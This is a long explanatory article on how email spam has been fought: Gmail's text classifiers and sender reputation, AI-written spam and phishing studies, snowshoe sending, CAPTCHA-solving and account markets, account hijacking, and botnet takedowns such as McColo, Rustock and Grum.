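They offered two pieces of evidence that this worked. The filter caught the overwhelming majority of spam, and users rarely felt the need to check their spam folders. From the second, they inferred that few wanted messages ended up there. That inference is weak because, as they acknowledged, many users hardly ever looked in the folder, and those users couldn't know what they had missed. The first piece of evidence is better, but it is evidence for the system as a whole.

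Gmail's history doesn't show which part of its spam filtering contributed most. Hearn recalls that the first release ran SpamAssassin, which Google soon replaced with a custom filter. He says the custom filter's "primary technique" was domain reputation.

The case for learned rules is stronger for new campaigns. Taylor and colleagues write that both the source and the content of a phishing campaign can change hourly. A learned rule can catch the first message from a source that has no reputation yet, if the message resembles earlier spam. Taylor and colleagues still list responding quickly to new campaigns among the problems they had not solved.

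### Why credit cannot be split between text and sender

The classifier and the reputation system each used the other's output. The classifier's verdicts helped set the sender's reputation score, and the rest of the filter could then weigh that score alongside the words in the message.

A hypothetical filter shows how this affects attempts to divide the credit between text and sender checks. The filter gives each message points for suspicious text and for a suspicious sender, and marks it as spam if the total is five or more. A hundred spam messages arrive.

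| Kind of message | Number | Text points | Sender points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar advertisement, known spammer | 60 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| New wording, known spammer | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Familiar advertisement, new sender | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Slightly suspicious text and sender | 20 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The filter catches all 100. The text points alone would have caught 70, and so would the sender points alone. An engineer could correctly credit the text classifier with 70 messages by testing it by itself, or with 30 by switching it off and counting the loss. That loss would grow over time, because the known spammers had earned some of their sender points through earlier verdicts on their text. With the text classifier off, new spammers would get bad scores more slowly.

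A filter can find some evidence only by considering a message's words and its authenticated domain together. Suppose Alice receives a message that says her bank statement is ready, and it passes authentication for a domain registered last week. The text is not suspicious, because her bank sends the same words every month. The domain has no bad record, and most new domains are harmless. The mismatch between the bank's usual wording and the week-old domain reveals the forgery.

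Google's explanation for bulk senders describes this kind of mixture. Kumaran, in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, attributes Gmail's success to "machine learning powered by user feedback". The signals he names are characteristics of the IP address, domains and subdomains, whether bulk senders authenticate their mail, and what users do. He doesn't mention wording. He was writing for companies that wanted their mail delivered, so he had reason to stress what they could control, but his list shows that when Google credits machine learning, it isn't necessarily crediting analysis of the text.

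### Google's figures since 2012

The share of spam that Google said it blocked improved most between 2012 and 2015. VentureBeat's *Gmail is now blocking 100 million more spam emails a day* reports that Google claimed to block 99% of spam in 2012 and 99.9% in 2015, when it credited artificial neural networks, programs that learn through many layers of simple calculations. If both figures are right, the number of spam messages that got through fell from ten in every thousand to one. Google also said that less than 0.05% of legitimate mail went to the spam folder. This is probably the best evidence in Google's favour, although the company changed other defences in the same years and did not publish how much each change contributed.

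In 2017 Google added a model that held back fewer than 0.05% of messages for a closer phishing check. According to ITPro, the model combined the reputation of links with their similarity to other links. *New Built-In Gmail Protections to Combat Malware in Attachments* (Somanchi, 2017) describes a similar approach to malware, which combined spam signals with information about the attachment and the sender.

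Two years later, Gmail added TensorFlow, Google's software for building machine-learning models. Kumaran (2019), in *Spam does not bring us joy*, wrote that it let Gmail block about 100 million more spam messages a day. The gains came from messages made of images, messages with hidden content, and new domains that hid a little spam among legitimate traffic. The first two categories concern content, and the third concerns senders.

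The figure of 100 million is hard to reconcile with Google's other figures. Kumaran said the new models caught spammers among the less than 0.1% that had been getting through. But Google had already claimed to block 10 million messages a minute, and at that rate at most about 14 million spam messages a day would have been getting through, too few for the new models to have found 100 million. Perhaps Google counted some messages that another part of the filter would have stopped anyway, which is easy to do when the parts overlap.

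The clearest result for text alone dates from 2023. Spammers were disguising words with look-alike letters from other alphabets, invisible characters and stuffed keywords. These tricks can disrupt the step in which a language program turns text into numbers. Google (2023) described a replacement for that step called RETVec, which builds the numbers from the characters of a word. Google trained it on altered text so that a misspelt word gets nearly the same numbers as the correct one. In Gmail's spam classifier, RETVec raised the detection rate by 38%, cut false positives by 19.4% and reduced the use of Google's machine-learning chips by 83%.

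This is progress against the "via gra" trick. It also implies that the older classifier caught at most about 72% of spam, because a detection rate that rose by 38% still can't exceed 100%. The rest of the filter must have caught most of the spam that classifier missed for the overall rate to reach 99.9%.

The language model that Google announced in December 2024 helped with the shortage of reliable labels. Google said the model let it review 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. Google also introduced a "supervisor" model, which weighs hundreds of signals when another part of the filter flags a risky message. It said users had reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. However, the authentication rules for bulk senders had taken effect between those two seasons, so the models may not account for the whole drop.

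In September 2025, Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) repeated the 99.9% figure, but only for phishing and malware. Google has said more about how it uses its newest models in advertising, where it faces many of the same fraudsters. WTOP News' *AI is a gold mine for spammers and scammers* (2026) reports that Google uses Gemini, its family of large language models, to judge advertisers' intentions from signals including account age, behaviour and campaign patterns. Google said Gemini caught over 99% of the ads that broke its rules in 2025 before anybody saw them, and that wrongful suspensions of advertisers fell by 80%. Google also suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts.

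Gmail's filtering malfunctioned on 24 January 2026. The Independent's *Google confirms Gmail filtering issue as users are flooded with warning emails* (2026) quotes Google's statement that Gmail was misclassifying mail and showing extra spam warnings. Promotional messages filled people's main inboxes. La Opinión's *Gmail se está llenando de spam y no es tu culpa* (2026) reports that some carried a banner warning that Gmail had not finished checking them for spam or malware. The fault shows that people notice quickly when the later checks stop working. But Google's statement did not identify the part that failed, and much of the mail that annoyed people was advertising that Gmail normally sorts into a separate tab.

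### Senders without a useful record

Content matters most when the sender's record is missing, as with a new sender, or misleading, as with a real user's account that an attacker has hijacked. If an attacker gets the password of Alice's friend, spam sent from his account passes authentication under a name she trusts, and a filter has to detect something odd in the message or in how the account behaves. Taylor and colleagues found outgoing spam harder to stop than incoming spam, partly because the sending provider often doesn't learn how recipients at other providers judged the mail.

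Targeted fraud gives filters even less evidence. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or a supplier and asks an employee for a payment. There may be only one message, with no link or attachment to check and no earlier recipient who could have reported it. According to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale*, such conversational attacks made up 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025.

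The percentage of spam a filter blocks is a poor measure of how well it stops spear phishing, which tailors each message to its victim. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Barracuda that spear phishing is only 0.1% of phishing email but plays a part in 66% of data breaches. On that estimate, a filter could block 99.9% of phishing email without catching any spear phishing.

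### Spam written by language models

Spammers were testing wording against filters long before they had language models. In *Filters*, a collection of posts for Word to the Wise, the consultant who signs as laura describes a profitable San Francisco company whose staff wrote test emails by hand. When one reached the inbox, the company sent that text in bulk until filters began blocking it, then tested again. The US Federal Trade Commission fined the company almost a million dollars in 2006. A language model can write such test emails for much less than it costs to pay staff.

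Many spammers now use AI to write their emails. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes a study with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The team trained programs to recognise machine-written text and calibrated them on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, almost all of which people must have written. By April 2025, the programs attributed 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise to AI. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes, and some were reworded copies of one another. They were no more urgent than human-written ones, which suggests that attackers were using AI to refine old tactics.

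The researchers studied messages that Barracuda had already detected, so their figures don't show that AI-written spam reaches more inboxes. The article says that most of the mail in the average *junk* folder is probably machine-written. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that better writing makes spam harder to detect, while co-author Asaf Cidon was not worried as long as the spam remained text, according to Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*.

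*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier laboratory tests in which older filters, built on keywords, sender reputation and similar signals, did much worse on text that a language model had rephrased. Rephrasing plausibly makes keyword matching less effective, but it does not change the sender's record, and a test on stored text may give the filter no live record to check.

Language models can also act as filters. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* tested two of them on 3,300 real emails and 19,800 machine-made variants. Both detected phishing well without special training, but their results depended on whether they received a message's metadata as well as its text. They struggled to tell spam from wanted mail, which is unsurprising because the answer depends on the recipient.

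*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model, on 381 emails. It classified 97.25% of them correctly and flagged no legitimate mail. The sample is too small to show whether a mail provider could use the model. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate and none had been flagged, the true rate of wrongly flagged mail could still be about 0.8%, roughly sixteen times the limit that Google claims for Gmail.

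The same study found that fully automated phishing emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts. Czybik and colleagues measured lower click rates in a much larger experiment, on about 7,700 employees of a German university who knew that a phishing exercise was coming. Their software searched Google for each target's address and downloaded the top results. Small language models running locally then condensed those pages into a profile and wrote a personal email, for about three cents per email in total. These emails got 10.0% of recipients to click, against 3.7% for a generic AI-written email and 4.1% for a generic human-written one. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each target reached 24.2%. Using AI made no real difference to generic phishing, but it personalised emails cheaply, which leaves a filter with fewer identical copies to match.

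For the main experiment, the researchers had the university exempt their server from its commercial spam filter. When they tested 3,949 emails against the filter, it flagged one. It did no better on the human-written messages, so the failure was not due to AI writing. The server also hosted the university's own phishing training, which may have made the filter less likely to flag its mail. Czybik and colleagues concluded that wording alone was a poor guide, but that the filter could have caught the campaign by its sender names, because they had repeatedly used the same few invented senders.

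## How spammers spread, bought and stole sender identities

Years before Czybik and colleagues' experiment, professional spammers had learned not to reuse sender identities that receivers could recognize. Some spread their mail over many IP addresses and domains of their own. Others sent it through webmail accounts that they opened in bulk or stole.

### Snowshoe sending

Snowshoe senders spread their spam over so many IP addresses and domains that none earns a bad reputation quickly, much as a snowshoe spreads a walker's weight over the snow. Unlike botnet operators, they rent their addresses legally. According to Word to the Wise's *Spamhaus rolls out anti-snowshoe filters* (2009), an honest company that needs 500 addresses asks its internet provider for one block and registers it under its own name. A snowshoe sender might instead have fifty blocks of 8 or 16 addresses scattered across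 the provider's network, with no real name on the registration.

As an invented example, suppose a spammer sends Alice's provider 10,000 messages a day from 400 such addresses, and one recipient in 200 reports them. Each address sends 25 messages a day and gets about one complaint every eight days, which is too few for the provider to judge it by. All 400 together get 50 complaints a day, but the provider can use that total only if it knows the addresses belong to one sender.

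By February 2009 this kind of spam accounted for 20 to 30% of all connections at typical mail servers, second only to botnets, according to Spamhaus' *A Snowshoe Winter* (2009). Spammers hid the computer that generated the spam on another network and sent the mail through the rented addresses. When a receiver blocked one range, the spammer only had to change a setting to use another. In CircleID's *Snowshoe Spam* (2014), a member of a team that tracked and blocked spammers' addresses and domains recalls that in 2009 five new ones seemed to appear within minutes of each one they blocked.

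The addresses cost money, though. Spamhaus quotes an offer of nine blocks of 256 addresses, spread across at least five providers, for $70,875 a month, including bandwidth for 8 million messages a day from each block. At full capacity, that is about 2.2 billion messages a month, or $33 per million. The seller would replace a block that Spamhaus had blacklisted, but only after at least 60 days.

Spammers also varied the message. Some sent only images, and some put the postal address that American law requires into an image, where a text filter would not find it. They stopped mailing people who reported them, so some hosting companies had trouble finding evidence of abuse. Other hosts had taken the spammers' money and were reluctant to look.

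### Finding the operator behind the addresses

In October 2009 Spamhaus began to list individual snowshoe addresses automatically. The program dropped each address a few days after it and its near neighbours had stopped sending. It also passed its findings to the people who maintained the Spamhaus Block List by hand. They listed the surrounding ranges and, where they could, matched them to a known spam operation. The spammers' registrations helped them, because the address blocks and domains belonged to unknown companies or were registered through services that hide the owner.

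Spamhaus reported in *Two month "snowshoe" trek results* (2009) that the new data had more than doubled the effectiveness of its block list, and that many hosting companies had ended their contracts with the spammers. Spamhaus published no counts, and two months gave spammers little time to adapt. Snowshoe sending survived, and Cisco found that it grew from 7% of spam in November 2013 to 15%, according to InternetNews' *Snowshow Spam on the Rise*.

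Linking domains to one operator later became harder. Investigators used to search ownership records for a name or telephone number to find other domains the same person had registered. Since European data protection law took full effect on 25 May 2018, registrars have redacted most of this information. Investigators can request it, but the answers come very slowly, according to CircleID's *Cybercriminals Weaponize Bulk Registered Domain Names* (2019).

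Authentication gave defenders another clue, because a spammer who wants to pass SPF from hundreds of machines has to list them publicly in the domain name system. In *Melting the Snow*, van der Toorn, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues used daily scans covering about 60% of the world's domains to pick out those with unusually many or unusually long records. A machine-learning classifier then sorted these candidates using 35 features of the records and no mail data. Because blocking a legitimate domain does harm, the researchers chose a cautious classifier. In a test it found only 46% of the blacklisted domains, but 98% of those it flagged were on a blacklist.

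Between May and September 2017 the program flagged 35,004 domains, and 93% of them appeared on an existing blacklist during that time. This figure overstates the method's value because the researchers had trained the program on blacklists. Most of the flagged domains were already on a blacklist or were added to one within two days. The program flagged 1,972 domains, about 6%, at least two days before they appeared on a blacklist, and its longest lead was 104 days.

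Those few domains still mattered to the Dutch research network SURFnet, which filters mail for most of the universities and colleges it connects. Over three months, its filter let through 1,135 messages that mentioned a flagged domain not yet on any blacklist. Adding two points to their spam scores would have caught about 590 of them, and SURFnet decided to do so. Fernandez, Korczyński and Duda (2022), in *Early Detection of Spam Domains with Passive DNS and SPF*, also used SPF data to look for spam domains early. They argued that blacklisting a domain after the spam has gone out achieves little, because the spammer has to register a new one for the next campaign.

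### Opening webmail accounts in bulk

A webmail account gave spammers a ready-made reputation. Mail from Gmail passed authentication under a domain that no receiver could reasonably block. Gmail left the user's IP address out of the message headers, so receivers could not blacklist the computer behind the account. Hearn writes that this made Gmail "the worlds biggest anonymous remailer" and that spammers' mail got past most filters. Gmail opened sign-ups to everyone in about 2006, and from then until 2010 much of its anti-spam work went into the sign-up page.

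Spammers paid people to solve CAPTCHAs, pictures of distorted letters that people can read and computers, at the time, mostly could not. This let the spammers' programs open thousands of accounts, which surprised Taylor and colleagues in 2007 because each registration required a CAPTCHA. Some people helped without knowing it, because a website made them solve the puzzle before they could see something else.

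By 2010, paying people to solve CAPTCHAs was a routine business. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues investigated it as both customers and workers for *Re: CAPTCHAs*. A program called GYC Automator would start registering a Gmail account and send the CAPTCHA to a service called DeCaptcher, which charged $2 per thousand CAPTCHAs. DeCaptcher passed it to a worker through a partner site that paid $1 per thousand, and the program typed the worker's answer into Google's form. Across the services they tested, half the answers came back within 14 seconds, and most services got 86 to 89% right.

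Wages fell as the work moved to countries with cheaper labour. In 2007 employers often offered $10 per thousand puzzles solved, and by 2010 $0.75 was common. Software did not replace these workers. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a program costing $10,000 to write and reading 30% of puzzles correctly would have to attempt 65 million before it was cheaper than people, and a website could change its puzzle long before then. With CAPTCHAs the defender made the new variants and the spammer had to recognise them, whereas in spam filtering the spammer invents new wording and the filter has to recognise it.

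Paid workers largely cancelled that advantage. In the tests, they got Google's CAPTCHA wrong about 14% of the time, so a thousand accounts would need around 1,160 attempts. At DeCaptcher's price, those attempts would cost $2.33, or less than a quarter of a cent per account.

### Google's sign-up filter and phone verification

Google therefore tried to detect the programs that filled in the form. Hearn built a system that generated a different encrypted script for each test, to make the scripts hard to reverse-engineer. Each script ran in the visitor's browser and checked for signs of automation. Hearn says of the automated sign-up programs that the system "entirely wiped them out", though he is judging his own work.

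When the filter flagged a visitor as suspicious, Google could ask for a telephone number and send a code to it. Nearly everybody has a telephone, so a real person who had been wrongly flagged could continue, but a spammer needed a supply of numbers. Hearn describes the aim as accounts that are free to anyone who wants one but cost money in bulk. The check can also take away honest users' anonymity, because in many countries people must show identification to get a SIM card, and a government can trace an account's owner through the number.

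Phone verification can raise the price of an account only so far, because once accounts sell for enough, a spammer can profit by buying SIM cards and discarding the numbers. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* is a ten-month study of 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts that researchers bought and a random sample of 300,000 that they examined with Google's help. It found that criminals routinely used free internet telephone services to get around the intended cost. Even so, slides on the same study by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, put the price of verified accounts at 10 to 100 times that of ordinary ones.

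### Account prices

Dealers sold accounts openly, and their prices roughly reflect how well each provider guarded its sign-up page. Hearn wrote in 2014 that Gmail accounts had cost about $25 per thousand when his team started and that the team had quadrupled the price, while Hotmail accounts still cost $10. Krebs on Security (2013) found a dealer in January 2013 that charged 30 cents per Gmail account ($150 for 500) and 3.5 cents per Yahoo account ($35 for a thousand).

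| Purchase | Price per thousand | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA answers, 2010 | commonly $2, sometimes $1 | Motoyama and colleagues |
| CAPTCHA answers, later | $0.70 | Thomas and colleagues |
| Mail.ru accounts | $5 | Thomas and colleagues |
| Yahoo accounts | $8 | Thomas and colleagues |
| Yahoo accounts, January 2013 | $35 | Krebs on Security |
| Hotmail accounts, 2014 | $10 | Hearn |
| Gmail accounts, before the sign-up filter | about $25 | Hearn |
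| Gmail accounts, 2014 | about $100 | Hearn |
| Gmail accounts, January 2013 | $300 | Krebs on Security |

The 2013 price for Gmail is three times Hearn's, but the two figures come from different dealers, more than a year apart, and the accounts may have differed in quality. Both dealers charged much more for Gmail than for its rivals. Demand may explain part of that gap, because a spammer would pay more for an account whose mail is more likely to arrive.

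The security company Cloudmark told the same blog that spam made up 22% of outgoing mail from Yahoo, 11% from Microsoft and 6% from Google. Andrew Conway, Cloudmark's lead software engineer, said that spammers use whichever provider resists them least. He said Google had much better methods for preventing bulk registration, and that both Google and Microsoft found and closed accounts that sent spam faster than Yahoo did. He suggested Yahoo's recent layoffs as a possible reason. His ranking matches the prices for Gmail and Yahoo, but the percentages also include spam from real users' hacked accounts.

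### Hijacked accounts

Sign-up filters cannot stop a spammer who takes over an account its owner opened years ago. According to Google's *An update on our war against account hijackers* (2013), spammers turned to this method in 2010 because filters were much more likely to let unwanted mail through if the recipient had written to the sender before. Hearn also dates the change to 2010 and attributes it to Gmail's success against the older techniques.

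The hijackers bought lists of usernames and passwords stolen from other websites. Many people reuse passwords, so some of these also opened Google accounts. Google saw one attacker try a million different accounts every day for weeks, and a gang try more than 100 accounts a second. Once the hijackers got into an account, they sent spam to everybody in its address book. They also commonly posed as the owner and claimed to be stranded abroad and in need of money.

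Google responded by checking more than the password. At each sign-in, its system used more than 120 variables to estimate how likely the person was to be the account's owner. If the sign-in came from a country an ocean away from the last one, for example, Google might ask for the telephone number on the account or the answer to a security question, which a criminal with a stolen list of passwords usually couldn't give.

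Hearn led the team that built this system and says it took about two and a half years to beat the hijackers. In February 2013 Google announced that the number of compromised accounts had fallen by 99.7% since the peak in 2011. If that is right, three accounts were being hijacked by then for every thousand at the peak. Measuring from the peak makes the drop look as large as possible. Google's accompanying chart counts legitimate accounts that it blocked for sending spam, so it would miss hijackers who read somebody's mail without sending any.

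Some outside evidence supports the claim. Grooten (2013), in *VB data supports Google's claim to having reduced compromised accounts*, compared the large webmail providers using data from Virus Bulletin's spam filter tests. He found a huge difference in Gmail's favour and did not think more careful users could explain all of it. His comparison shows that Gmail was doing better than Yahoo and Microsoft, but not how much Gmail had improved.

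The checks also hindered honest users. In a comment on Google's announcement, one commuter complained that he had to prove his identity almost every day because he signed in from changing addresses. Another reader had changed telephone numbers and could no longer get into the account.

Hijackers who worked by hand were harder to shut out. They tricked people into typing their passwords into imitation login pages. USA Today's *Hijackers get up close and personal with hacked accounts* reports a study in which Google researchers planted the passwords of decoy accounts. The hijackers entered 20% of the accounts within half an hour and 50% within seven hours. The best imitation pages fooled 45% of visitors, and the worst fooled 3%. Hijacking by hand takes a person's time for every account, so it can't replace a program that tries a million accounts a day.

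### The contest over links

Whatever account a spammer used, the message still had to bring the reader to a shop, so Hearn calls links a "critical battleground". At first the spam contained ordinary links, and filters blocked any message with a link they had seen in spam. Spammers then broke up the web address and asked readers to reassemble it. Many readers couldn't or wouldn't, and profits fell.

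Spammers next began registering domains in bulk and discarding them after brief use. iTnews' *Spammers snap up 6,000 Russian domains* describes spammers who registered up to 600 .ru domains at once and advertised each for only a couple of hours. Hao, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the Domain Registration Behavior of Spammers*, examined the 12.8 million .com domains registered between March and July 2012. About 134,000 of them, or 1%, later turned up in spam or on a blacklist. More than 60% of the .com domains in the spam that the researchers collected appeared on only one day. A blacklist that needed a day to react would have listed those domains too late to block the spam.

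The same data suggested that defenders could intervene when domains were registered. Ten registrars (companies that sell domain names) had sold 70% of the spammers' domains but only about 20% of all new ones. Spammers also bought domains in batches, which caused sudden spikes in registrations. Spamhaus was already using information from the time of registration, and it listed new domains much earlier than a rival blacklist did. Some spammers avoided suspicion of new domains by buying expired ones with clean histories.

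When China began to require a paper application and a copy of the applicant's identification to register a domain, spammers turned to Russian domains. eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* reports that one-third of the distinct domains that the security company M86 saw in spam that August ended in .ru. In response, filters began to judge domains by their endings. Hearn recalls that the reputation of cheap endings such as .cc "went into freefall", which also hurt legitimate sites that used them.

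According to Hearn, spammers eventually ran out of domain endings they could abuse as registrars cracked down. It may have looked that way from Gmail, but Spamhaus later cited the registrar Namecheap's bulk registration tool, Beast Mode, as an example of how easily criminals could still get throwaway domains.

Spammers also began to use other people's domains. They opened free blogs on blogspot.com or livejournal.com, where a filter that blocked the whole domain would also have blocked millions of innocent pages. For the same reason, they used URL shorteners, which turn a long link into a short one on the shortener's own domain. Hearn says every shortener became a "war zone". Some spammers broke into ordinary websites. This worked less well because most small sites rarely appear in wanted mail and so have no strong reputation to steal, but the break-ins gave spammers passwords.

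A filter could score each blog separately from the site that hosted it. The hosting company could also delete the page, which made the spam useless even in mailboxes it had already reached. Google connected its spam filter to its hosting services to delete a page automatically once its reputation fell. The first versions were too slow, so Hearn built one that worked in real time. He gives no figures for how much spam it stopped, and it worked only on pages that Google hosted.

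### Senders too large to block

Large services still give spammers some of the protection that Gmail gave them in 2006. In *Re: Worsening google service reputation and abuse*, an August 2025 post to a network operators' mailing list, Binderberger (2025) described the position of a company that buys its email from Google or Microsoft as "good luck blocking 'me'". This was his opinion, and he gave no measurements. His own mail, sent from a private domain on a rented server, had recently been refused for "Excessive Spam", although he could find no blacklist with his address on it. The refusal message gave no details beyond an instruction to come back when he had fixed the problem.

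## Botnet takedowns and prosecutions

Blocking one infected computer barely affects a spammer who controls a million of them. A takedown targets the few servers he uses to command them all, and a prosecution targets the spammer himself.

### How a botnet receives its orders

Outsiders usually can't connect to an infected home computer, because its router or firewall blocks connections the computer did not request. So the bot first contacts a control server, at an address the malware's author wrote into the program, and the server replies with instructions. Rustock, the largest spam botnet of 2010, sent its bots templates for building messages, according to Krebs on Security (2011). Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) reports that company researchers watched a single Rustock computer send 7,500 messages in 45 minutes.

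This arrangement lets the operator change a campaign on a few servers instead of on every infected machine. But bots that lose their servers get no new templates, and they can't learn the address of a replacement. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels take a nose dive as Rustock apparently taken down* (2011) estimated that Rustock had 815,000 infected computers and about 26 control servers. Krebs on Security put the number of servers at more than 100, which is still very few for a botnet of that size.

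*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways operators can protect their servers. They can spread the servers over several countries or keep changing the IP addresses behind a domain name. They can also use a domain generation algorithm, which lets each bot compute a fresh list of domain names, for example from the date. The operator computes the same list and registers one of the names, and the bots find the new server there. Defenders have to block or buy all of the names.

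### McColo, November 2008

McColo was a small hosting company with servers in San Jose, California. Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now* (2008) names four large botnets with control servers there: Rustock, Srizbi, Pushdo and Mega-D. Spamhaus and others had complained about the company for years.

On 10 November 2008 Brian Krebs, then a Washington Post reporter, took security researchers' evidence to the companies that connected McColo to the internet. Hurricane Electric investigated and disconnected McColo within an hour, and Global Crossing also disconnected it. The mail security company IronPort saw the connection go down at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time on 11 November, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008).

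Spam fell at once, and Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* reported about 60% fewer attempts to deliver it. Other estimates of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%, partly because some companies counted only the spam left after their blacklists had refused most botnet mail.

The bots remained intact. The security company FireEye saw nearly 93,000 Srizbi bots still trying to contact the missing servers. On Saturday 15 November a reseller reconnected McColo through another network, Telia, and the bots started sending spam again. Telia cancelled the connection within hours.

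Many of the control servers had already moved from Intercage, a similar host that lost its connection that October, and some were now moving to Russia. Spamhaus expected the operators to infect many more computers with malware that did not depend on McColo's addresses. It also assumed that the disconnection had spoiled any police investigation of McColo's customers.

Spam began to rise again after two weeks. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reported that Google's weekly average had returned to its level before the disconnection by the second half of March 2009. Google's researchers suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets, or running them below full capacity to avoid notice.

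### Rustock, March 2011

The Rustock botnet survived the shutdown of McColo. Virus Bulletin put Rustock's average output in 2010 at 44 billion messages a day, while Microsoft cited reports of up to 30 billion. The botnet went silent in late December 2010 and returned in January, so experts were cautious when it stopped again on 16 March 2011.

This time Microsoft had been preparing for about six months. It sued the unknown operators and obtained a court order without notifying them. Microsoft's *Initial Revelations and Results of the Rustock Takedown* (2011) explains that the company had argued the operators would move to other addresses if they were warned.

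Microsoft also wanted to seize Rustock's servers. Its court order against an earlier botnet, Waledac, had covered 276 domain names but no servers. Microsoft's lawyer Richard Boscovich turned to the Lanham Act, the American trademark law, which lets companies seize counterfeit goods a few days before arguing their case in court. Rustock's spam used Pfizer's trademark to advertise fake Viagra and Microsoft's name to advertise lotteries. Boscovich expected to find the templates for these emails on the servers' hard drives. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, objected that a hard drive may also hold data unrelated to the case.

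The operation had to close every route between the operators and the bots at about the same time:

1. US marshals and Microsoft staff seized servers from five hosting companies in seven cities.
2. The companies that connected these hosts to the internet cut off the IP addresses written into the bots.
3. Dutch police helped to dismantle the control servers outside the United States.
4. The court gave Microsoft control of more than 1,500 domain names that the bots could use as a fallback.
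5. Microsoft bought further names that the bots might try later, and China's computer emergency team blocked the registration of others there. Boscovich said that buying names could become "very expensive".

Rustock's output dropped to almost nothing. Symantec measured 40.4% less spam worldwide on 17 March than a week earlier, according to Brewster's *The impact of the Rustock takedown*. Other botnets quickly made up some of the difference, and eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011) reported only a slight fall in spam for March as a whole.

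Spam nevertheless stayed below its old level. Microsoft's *Spam levels still lower a year after Rustock* (2012) cites the security company Commtouch, which counted about 150 billion spam messages a day just before the takedown and 94 billion in early 2012, a fall of 37%. The German company eleven found a larger drop in spam, 61.2% between February 2011 and February 2012, according to its press release in Dark Reading, *Rustock Botnet* (2012). But the remaining mail was more dangerous, as eleven also saw phishing rise 145% and mail carrying malware rise 50.5% over the same year.

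These figures don't show that the takedown alone kept spam down for a year. Spam had been falling since the summer of 2010, and other things had happened in the meantime, including the closure of SpamIt, a business that paid spammers a commission on pill sales.

### Grum, July 2012

FireEye and its partners took down Grum without a court order or the police. Infosecurity Magazine's *Takedown of Grum botnet completed* reports that FireEye found four control servers, whose IP addresses were hard-coded into the bots. Two of the servers were in the Netherlands, one in Panama and one in Russia. Krebs on Security (2012) describes what followed.

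The Dutch hosting company disconnected its two servers when FireEye asked. Russia's computer emergency team replied that the addresses FireEye had reported were not Russian. FireEye then went to the network that connected the Russian host to the internet, and that network cut off about 256 addresses around the server. The Panamanian host gave in too. Grum's operator set up new servers in Ukraine, and the defenders also had those disconnected.

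Before the Grum botnet was taken down, about 120,000 of its IP addresses sent spam each day. That number soon fell to 21,505, and a month later Spamhaus saw only 150 to 500 and considered the botnet dead. But Spamhaus' *Spam botnets* (2012) also reported that another botnet, Festi, had already replaced Grum's spam with about as much of its own. Festi had started to grow shortly before the takedown, and at its peak Spamhaus detected nearly 300,000 of its addresses in one day.

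### Twelve takedowns compared

Most reports of takedowns compare spam just before and just after, although spam volumes jump about even when nobody intervenes. Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, tried to separate the two. They used ten years of mail to one spam trap, more than 127 billion messages, and matched the senders to 260 internet providers in 60 countries. For each week they computed

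W = IP addresses sending spam / customers

Their model predicts W from the previous week's value and from factors such as a country's wealth. It then adds a coefficient for each week after a takedown, and the total change is

change in W = e^(sum of the coefficients) − 1

For Rustock, the coefficients over six weeks add up to about −0.15, so the change is e^(−0.15) − 1, or −13.9%. The table shows six of the twelve takedowns.

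| Takedown | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | disconnection | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Bredolab, 2010 | seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock, 2011 | seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Hermes-Carberp, 2012 | arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum, 2012 | disconnection | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut, 2013 | disconnection | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Six of the twelve takedowns reduced the number of spam senders in the first week. Only three still showed a reduction after six weeks, and for one of them, Waledac, it was just 3.5%. The two larger reductions both involved seizures, but Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that two cases are too few to show that seizure was the reason. They thought other measures had probably done more to reduce spam overall.

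The individual figures are uncertain. The McColo result conflicts with Google's data, in which spam took four months to recover. Spammers may have infected more computers that each sent less spam, but Edwards and colleagues got essentially the same results when they counted messages instead of computers. They warn that their spam trap may have caught spam from only a few unsophisticated gangs.

Bredolab's result may depend on when its six-week window ended. In October 2010 Dutch police shut down 143 of the botnet's command centres and caught one suspect. Spam fell by a third but was back at its mid-October level about ten days later, according to Kaspersky's *A Short, Sharp Shock for Spam*. It was low again in December, when the six-week window closed, and in early January, then returned to its September level by late January. Some windows also overlap, so Bredolab's figure may include the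 effect of SpamIt's closure, and Grum's figure may include the effect of the Hermes-Carberp arrest.

### Why some botnets stayed down

The takedowns that lasted left the operators no way to reach their bots. Microsoft's *Researchers knock out the Grum botnet* reports that, according to FireEye, once Grum's master server was gone, the infected machines could not communicate with a new one, and the operators would "have to build from scratch". The Ukrainian servers were a threat presumably because one of the original servers was still running and could direct the bots to them. Rustock had a fallback, but Microsoft blocked it by taking control of the domain names.

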